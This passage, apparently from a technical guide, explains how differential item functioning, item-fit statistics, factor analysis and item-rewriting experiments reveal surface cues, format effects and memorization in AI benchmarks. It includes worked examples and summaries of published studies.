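Suppose ten of 200 items each favour X by 0.5 and have pass rates near 50%. Then $P_j(1-P_j)$ is about 0.25, and each item raises an X model's expected score by about an eighth of a mark. Together they add about 1.2 marks out of 200, or 0.6 percentage points. That could reverse the order of two AI models half a percentage point apart, but it cannot explain a lead of five points.

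The same DIF matters less on easy items. If the pass rate is 95%, the ten items add only 0.1 points. Larger shifts matter more, and ten items with pass rates near 50% add 1.3 points if each shifts by 1.14, the average for translated MGSM items in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*

The share of flagged items does not show how far a benchmark's scores are wrong, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. Across MGSM and Global MMLU, that study found an average shift of about 22 percentage points for an AI model whose ability equals the item's difficulty. The total would move by a similar amount if every item shifted in the same direction, but it might hardly move if half became easier and half harder.

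On the example benchmark, DIF gives X's models about three extra correct answers in total, or 1.5 points. Rewriting every LaTeX item in plain words would remove about 0.5 of those points. The remaining 1 point comes from X's models being better at matrices and is a legitimate part of their score.

### Keeping, revising, removing or reporting separately

The evaluator can now decide what to do with each flagged item:

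| What the evaluator found | What to do |
|---|---|
| The item draws on an ability that the benchmark should measure | Keep it |
| A surface feature causes the DIF and is easy to change | Revise the item and test it again |
| The item has a fault that nobody can repair | Remove it and write a replacement on the same topic |
| Several items measure a distinct ability on which the groups differ | Keep them and report a separate score |
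| Nobody can explain the flag | Keep the item, mark it, and report the total with and without it |

Revising a flagged item is usually better than removing it because revision keeps the item's subject in the benchmark. But a revised item is a new item with its own difficulty, and the revision might introduce another fault. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends trying revised items on a sample of AI models before using them. Older scores are not comparable with scores on the revised benchmark, so the evaluator should give the revised benchmark a new version number and rerun the older AI models on it.

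Separate scores show a difference that the total would hide. In the summarization example, Stanford AIMS Lab reports factual accuracy and coherence separately. But separate scores are less precise because each is based on fewer items. If each set of items is a sample of the questions that the designers could have asked, a 50% score has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points with 200 items and 11 with 20. A separate matrix score on the example benchmark would therefore need more matrix items to be useful.

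Removing every flagged item takes no judgement, but it can narrow what a test measures. If the evaluator deletes all 20 matrix items, X's lead falls from 1.5 points to about 0.3, which looks fairer, but the "mathematics" score no longer covers matrices. Similarly, if testers removed the writing items in Maeda and Lu's data because they favour girls, an English test would become mostly a reading test.

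Repeating the process with new groups narrows the benchmark further. An evaluator might delete the topics on which X's models are unusually good, then those on which open models are, and then those on which large models are. The remaining items would cover only topics on which no group stands out, so the benchmark would show much less about what particular AI models are good at. To prevent this, the evaluator can set a minimum number of items for each sub-domain and replace every deleted item with another from the same sub-domain.

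### A checklist for published claims

Salaudeen and colleagues warn that no single checklist can settle every question of validity. A few questions can still reveal how much support a study gives to the claim that DIF analysis found a spurious feature:

1. Does the study define the construct, and explain why the feature is not part of it without relying on the flags?
2. Did the researchers name the feature before seeing the results, or confirm it afterwards on other items or AI models?
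3. Was there a reason to expect the groups to differ in how they handle the feature?
4. Do the flags persist with other reasonable anchors and matching scores?
5. How many unrelated AI models were in each group, and how many false flags did the same procedure produce on data without DIF?
6. How common is the feature among unflagged items?
7. What else differs between items with the feature and items without it?
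8. Did anyone change only the feature, and did the gap between the groups change as a result?
9. How many points does the feature add to the total score, and does it alter any ranking?
10. If the researchers removed items, what does the benchmark no longer cover?

Good answers to questions 2 to 5 support the claim that the items work differently for the groups. Questions 6 and 7 concern whether the feature is associated with that difference, and only question 8 tests whether the feature causes it. Whether the feature counts as spurious always depends on the answer to question 1.

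*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, the HarmBench audit, does well on the earlier questions. It specified both comparisons in advance, simulated its threshold and tried several matching scores. But it used existing leaderboard results and did not rewrite any items, so it cannot show which feature, if any, caused the remaining flags.

Peter and colleagues' repair of the French MGSM grader is stronger evidence about a cause, although they were not doing a DIF analysis. They changed only how the grader read numbers, and this closed almost the whole gap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. How a correct number is punctuated is clearly not part of mathematical reasoning. But the comparison included only one AI model from each developer, so it does not show that the developers' models differ in general.

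## Surface features that the method cannot detect

DIF analysis compares groups, so it misses any surface feature that affects both groups equally. It also misses features that affect nearly every item, because these become part of the score used for matching. Collecting more responses to the same items does not reveal either kind of feature.

### A cue that helps everyone

The equation for construct-irrelevant variance splits a result into construct, nuisance and item-specific parts. As the LaTeX example showed, equally able groups then differ on item $j$ only by the item's dependence on the nuisance, $\gamma_j$, times the gap in average nuisance ability $N$:

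$$\gamma_j\big(E[N_i\mid\theta,1]-E[N_i\mid\theta,0]\big)$$

If the bracket is zero, so is the expected DIF, however large $\gamma_j$ is and however much the nuisance raises scores.

For pass/fail results, the nuisance produces no DIF only if it has the same distribution in both groups, not just the same average. Suppose the cue has no effect on Y's models, but adds 1.5 to the log-odds of passing for half of X's models and subtracts 1.5 for the other half. Among models with ability one unit above the item's difficulty, 73% of Y's pass but only 65% of X's. One unit below, 27% of Y's pass and 35% of X's. This is non-uniform DIF, but an analyst with 50 AI models per developer would probably miss it.

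Now take a benchmark of 100 multiple-choice items, all of difficulty 0. On 30 of them the correct answer is the longest option, and this cue adds 1 to every AI model's log-odds of success:

| Ability | Pass rate without the cue | X's models with the cue | Y's models with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 88% |

An AI model of ability 0 gains 23 points on each of the 30 items, or about seven points on the whole benchmark. Yet the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is exactly 1 in every ability band. The fitted response model attributes the cue to the items' difficulty, since

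$$\theta_i+1-b_j=\theta_i-(b_j-1)$$

An item of difficulty 0 with the cue produces the same responses as an honest item of difficulty −1.

A cue like this does not change how the AI models rank, so someone who only wants to know whether one developer's models beat another's can ignore it. But it undermines claims about absolute performance, such as "this AI model solves 57% of the problems". It also distorts comparisons with people if people gain less from the cue, in which case a DIF analysis comparing AI models with people could reveal it.

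### A nuisance on every item

The method cannot detect a nuisance feature that every item shares, because no item then looks faulty. Even when only 60 of 100 items contained LaTeX, matching on the total score made the clean items look faulty.

Suppose every item depends equally on the construct, and the nuisance ability of X's models exceeds that of Y's by $\Delta$. Let $\bar\gamma$ be the average of $\gamma_j$ over the benchmark. If an X model and a Y model have the same average result, the X model's true ability must be lower by $\bar\gamma\Delta$. Its expected advantage on item $j$ is therefore

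$$\gamma_j\Delta-\bar\gamma\Delta=(\gamma_j-\bar\gamma)\Delta$$

DIF analysis measures how far an item's dependence on a nuisance factor departs from the benchmark's average. If every item depends on that factor equally, no item shows DIF, and the analyst sees only impact, which is an overall difference in performance between the groups.

Output format is a realistic example. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 21.1% require at least some answers in a structured format such as JSON. If this requirement lowers the log-odds of Y's models by 0.5 on every item, a Y model that would have passed half the items passes only 38%, and an analyst would conclude that Y's models are less able. The review recommends testing formatting skills separately and allowing retries.

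*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) suggests this problem is common. It tested four AI models on seven tasks with five "wrappers", instructions meant to change only the form of the output. Whether a program could parse the answer explained much of the difference in accuracy between wrappers.

Multiple choice can have a similar effect. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) compared ways of grading one small AI model, Qwen2.5 7B, on hard mathematics problems. Agreement with the correct grades was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Multiple-choice grading reached only 0.26, mostly because the model picked right answers to problems it could not solve without the options. When the model answered freely and another small AI model compared its answers with the reference answers, agreement was 0.97. On other benchmarks,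 switching to free answers also changed the rankings of several AI models. A DIF analysis of the multiple-choice results alone would not reveal this, because every item has the same format.

### Why one benchmark cannot separate the two

If every item depends on the construct $\theta_i$ and the nuisance $N_i$ in the same proportion, the responses depend only on the sum $\lambda\theta_i+\gamma N_i$, and no calculation can recover the two values from that sum.

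Items that vary in their dependence provide more information, but still not enough. Stanford AIMS Lab shows that two different accounts of the abilities behind a benchmark can imply identical data. Take two problems in plain words and two in LaTeX, scored on a continuous scale. Results on problems of the same kind correlate at 0.64, and results on problems of different kinds at 0.32. These are two possible explanations:

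| | Two related abilities | One general ability and two special ones |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Each ability explains 64% of the variance on its own problems, and the abilities correlate at 0.5 | The general ability explains 32% of the variance on every problem, and a special ability another 32% on each kind |
| Same kind of problem | 0.64 | 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 |
| Different kinds | 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32 | 0.32 |

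Under the second explanation, one might call the general ability mathematical reasoning and the special LaTeX ability a nuisance, but the first explanation includes no such general ability. The correlations fit both explanations equally well, and they would fit just as well if the general ability were memory for published problems.

More information has to come from changing the items, from other benchmarks or formats, or from knowledge of what the items contain.

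### Changing the items and running them again

If a cue helps every AI model, an evaluator can detect it by removing it and testing the models again. For example, if all the models lose 23 points on items where the correct answer is no longer the longest option, the evaluator can see the effect without comparing groups of models.

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested answer order in this way. They gave four AI models 1,140 MMLU questions and all 1,172 questions in ARC-Challenge, a grade-school science test, and rotated the options so that each appeared in every position. A "flip" means the model chose different options in different rotations.

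| AI model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flips | Spread across positions on MMLU | ARC-Challenge flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.4 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.3 | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 | 30.0% |

The spread is the standard deviation, in percentage points, of a model's success rates across the positions of the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on more than a fifth of the MMLU questions, but position made almost no difference to its average success. An analyst who coded items by answer position would miss these flips because the gains and losses cancel out. When the researchers asked Llama to reason before answering, its spread fell from 5.6 to 0.8, but its flip rate hardly changed.

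Not every flip lowers an AI model's score. A model that can't answer a question correctly switches easily between options. In *Maya a1* (2026), a study of a small decision model, the base version was right 41.6% of the time on questions where it flipped and 78.6% on the others. Flips are therefore partly a sign of difficulty, and an evaluator interested in scores should also report how much accuracy changes.

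Testing only a few orders misses many unstable questions. In the same study, two random orders exposed 77% of the unstable questions with three options but only 48% of those with twelve. Four orders exposed 82% of those with twelve. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) similarly notes that evaluators overestimate worst-case accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly in every order, when they try only some of the orders.

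Wording and layout also affect scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites earlier research in which prompt formatting changed LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, and GPT-3.5's by a median of 6.4 points. Newer AI models seem less sensitive, although the studies tested different kinds of changes. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's performance on MMLU by roughly 2%, and that the variability from such changes is large enough to reorder leaderboards.

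These experiments test only the changes someone thought of making. For example, *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) used questions with 20 options and found that shuffling all the options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers. When the three most plausible options kept their positions and letters, shuffling the other 17 still changed 15.3% of its answers, even though the model gave those 17 almost no probability when it judged each option separately. For Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 11.0% and 6.0%. An evaluator who moved only the correct answer would have missed this effect.

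### Taking the question away

A partial-input test gives an AI model the answer options but withholds something it should need, usually the question. If the model scores above chance, the options contain information about which one is correct.

Chandak and Goel's team trained a small AI model to pick correct answers from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not seen. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. MMLU-Pro's designers had used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, which apparently made the right ones easier to recognize. These figures show how much information the options contain about the correct answer, not how much of it AI models use when they can see the question. Without the training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

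Success without the question can also come from legitimate reasoning. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 AI models only the answer options. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of the ARC questions correctly. They then studied the written reasoning of three models. When a model tried to guess the missing question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it chose the right answer, but only 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Working out a question from its answer options takes knowledge of science, so it isn't a simple trick.

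Other successes did depend on tricks. One item asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned this distinction into an automatic check that flags a shortcut only if AI models find the answer from the options alone but guess the question incorrectly. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the share of suspicious items from 83% to 6%. The check relies on an AI model's written reasoning reflecting how it chose its answer, which is plausible but hard to prove.

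Testing an AI model on the answer options alone cannot reveal a cue in the question, or a cue that works only when the model sees the question and options together.

### Measuring the same thing in several formats

The multitrait-multimethod matrix, which Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959, compares several constructs, each measured in several formats. If scores reflect the construct, multiple-choice reasoning scores should correlate more strongly with free-answer reasoning scores than with multiple-choice knowledge scores.

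The correlations below are invented and are based on a correlation of 0.6 between reasoning and knowledge. In the middle column, the construct explains 80% of the variance in scores and the format explains 10%. In the last column, the construct explains 50% and the format 40%.

| Scores compared | Construct dominates | Format matters too much |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct and format, repeated | 0.90 | 0.90 |
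| Same construct, different formats | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Different constructs, same format | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Different constructs and formats | 0.48 | 0.30 |

In the last column, two multiple-choice tests of different constructs correlate more strongly than two tests of the same construct. An evaluator could reasonably conclude that skill at multiple choice contributes a good deal to the scores. But even with 50 unrelated AI models, the correlations of 0.50 and 0.70 have standard errors of about 0.11 and 0.07, so smaller differences would be hard to establish.

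The design needs versions of the items that differ in format but not in content. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) uses multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in and open-ended versions of each question. A nuisance feature shared by all the formats, such as difficult English, would still look like part of the construct.

This method also misses any cue that helps every AI model equally. For example, adding seven points to every model's multiple-choice score leaves all the correlations unchanged. Other methods that look for patterns in how AI models differ have the same limitation, because they can detect a cue only if its effect varies between models.

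### Finding patterns without groups

Item factor analysis looks for sets of items on which the same AI models do well. Unlike DIF analysis, it needs no groups chosen in advance. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the OpenEval collection, applies item factor analysis to a bAbI benchmark task meant to test deduction. A typical item includes the facts that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, followed by the question of what Emily is afraid of.

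The items fell into three clusters that closely matched the items' answers. One contained all 240 items whose answer was "sheep", another contained 326 of the 332 "wolf" items, and the third contained nearly all of the "mouse" and "cat" items. AI models therefore seem to differ partly in which animal they tend to name, perhaps because a wolf is the obvious animal to fear.

The same analysis gave a more reassuring result for MMLU-Pro. GPT-5 suggested descriptions of the benchmark's four main factors, and the researchers revised them. The factors resembled kinds of thinking, such as multi-step calculation and factual recall, more than school subjects. As a check, the researchers compared the factors with two other benchmarks, GPQA and a set of Olympiad mathematics problems. They expected the calculation factor to correlate with both, and a factor for judging cases to correlate more with GPQA.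 The results broadly matched these expectations. The researchers treat this as descriptive evidence, since the labels are interpretations and others might fit too.

Latent space response models produce maps like the one in *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, published in November 2026. They subtract the distance between an AI model's position $\mathbf p_i$ and an item's position $\mathbf q_j$ from the Rasch log-odds:

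$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\theta_i-b_j-\lVert\mathbf p_i-\mathbf q_j\rVert$$

On BIG-Bench Hard, items with the answer "yes" clustered in one area and items with the answer "no" in another. The researchers scored this grouping on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means that every item's ten nearest neighbours from the same task share its answer. Yes/no items scored 0.96, and items answered with a letter scored 0.37.

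In a task about who is lying, one AI model answered all 122 "yes" items correctly and none of the 128 "no" items. Another did the reverse. If both were in the same group in a DIF analysis, their biases would largely cancel.

These tendencies can change rankings substantially. A variant of Phi-3 Mini and a DeepSeek R1 model answered 3,253 and 3,239 of the 5,761 items correctly. When the researchers removed the estimated effect of answer category from the scores, the Phi variant fell from 396th to 814th of 1,348 AI models and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. The median AI model moved 61 places.

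The grouping depends partly on how evaluators score the answers. In a separate test on four benchmarks, the grouping was stronger when evaluators compared the probabilities of the labels, such as "(B)", than when they compared the probabilities of the full option texts. But "yes" and "no" items may also differ in content. A bias toward "yes" shared by every AI model would only make the "yes" items look easier and would not appear on the map.

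### Memorized items

Memorization is a useful test case because its effect depends heavily on which AI models have seen an item. Suppose seeing an item of difficulty 2 in training adds 3 to an AI model's log-odds of success. If the model's ability is 0, its chance of passing rises from 12% to 73%.

If all of X's models have seen this one item and none of Y's have, the item has a DIF of 3, which even a small study should detect. If all the AI models have seen it, the DIF is zero and the item's difficulty appears to be −1. If half of each developer's models have seen it, the DIF between developers is also zero.

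Item-fit statistics can help in the last case. They compare each result $X_{ij}$ with the chance of success $P_{ij}$ that the Rasch response model predicts:

$$\text{Outfit}_j=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{(X_{ij}-P_{ij})^2}{P_{ij}(1-P_{ij})},\qquad \text{Infit}_j=\frac{\sum_i(X_{ij}-P_{ij})^2}{\sum_iP_{ij}(1-P_{ij})}$$

Infit and outfit should both be near 1. Stanford AIMS Lab treats values above 1.3 as a sign of erratic responses and values below 0.7 as a sign that an item is too predictable. Outfit is more sensitive than infit to surprises, such as a weak AI model solving a hard problem.

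In a hypothetical sample of 50 AI models with ability −1 and 50 with ability 1, 12 of the weaker ones and 13 of the stronger ones answer an item correctly, because some of the weaker ones have memorized it. The item's fitted difficulty is about 1.35, which gives each weaker AI model only a 9% chance of success. The 12 unexpected successes raise outfit to about 1.7 and infit to 1.3, so an analyst would examine the item.

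But if half of the stronger AI models had memorized a difficulty-2 item instead, the item's outfit statistic would be about 0.7. The item would separate strong models from weak ones unusually well and might look like one of the best on the benchmark.

| AI models that have memorized the item | DIF between X and Y | Item fit |
|---|---|---|
| All of X's, none of Y's | Large | Often poor, depending on how able X's models are |
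| Some weak ones from each developer | None | Poor |
| Some strong ones from each developer | None | Good, or suspiciously regular |
| All | None | Good |
| All of X's, for every item on the benchmark | None | Good |

In the bottom row, memorization contributes to the matching score, so it looks like ability. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a similar case, a coding benchmark whose items come from a programming-tutorial site. Models trained on that site score highest. The rankings are stable and the benchmark passes every internal check, even though it measures memorization.

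Evaluators can expose memorization in every row by comparing results on published items with results on private items or items written after training ended. The two sets need to be equally difficult, because otherwise a gap in results could reflect difficulty rather than memorization.

Searching the web for published items gives weaker evidence. *BenchMarker* did this for 12 benchmarks and found 47% of its TruthfulQA sample online. On MMLU, ten AI models averaged 85% on the items found online and 75% on the rest, but on eight of the 12 benchmarks they did slightly better on the items not found online. Removing the online items did not change the ranking of the ten models. Either memorization had little effect, or it helped all ten by similar amounts, in which case a DIF analysis would have missed it too.

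### Whether DIF analysis is still worth doing

Evaluators may not need DIF analysis at all, because they can alter items and rerun them on the same AI models. This directly measures a feature's effect on each model, including effects that all the models share. It needs no groups, anchor items or matching score, and it works with a single model. A DIF flag leads only to a hypothesis, which the evaluator still has to test by altering the item.

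Statistical correction is also a poor substitute for rerunning the evaluation. In the November 2026 study, the researchers scored 17 AI models by option label and by option text, and the two rankings correlated at 0.98. When they used their response model to remove the effect of the labels from the label-based ranking, the correlation fell to 0.88. An evaluator who wanted the text-based ranking would have done better to use the uncorrected label scores, and best to score the text directly.

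However, rerunning an evaluation on altered items is easy only once someone has good ones. *BenchMarker* asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen 235B to repair writing faults in TruthfulQA questions, and told them what the faults were. The models introduced a new fault in 56% to 68% of their rewrites. MMLU-Pro's added options caused similar problems. In one item about the change in an atomic number, the correct answer is "zero" and a wrong option is "does not change". Shuffling options avoids these problems, but most changes of wording do not.

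DIF analysis can also use existing responses, including those of AI models that developers have since withdrawn. It tests every item for differences nobody predicted, whereas an experiment tests one suspected feature at a time. It can also examine differences that rewording an item doesn't change, such as those between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*.

Researchers can also combine the two approaches. For example, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* applied DIF analysis to translated versions of the same questions.

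When evaluators suspect a specific surface feature and can test it by changing the items, rerunning the evaluation makes more sense than DIF analysis, mainly because an effect shared by all the groups produces no DIF. DIF analysis is more useful when nobody knows what to change, although evaluators can also search the same responses with factor analysis or latent space maps, which don't require groups. DIF analysis is particularly useful for checking a claim about named groups, such as "X's models reason better than Y's", because it identifies the items on which that comparison depends.

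Evaluators may not have time to rewrite every item. If they write two new drafts of each item and spend ten minutes checking each draft, the checking would take about 167 hours for 500 items, but only about seven hours for 20 flagged items. An evaluator who doesn't rewrite every item should rewrite a random sample of unflagged items as well as the flagged ones, because a cue that helps every AI model is as likely to be in an unflagged item as in a flagged one.
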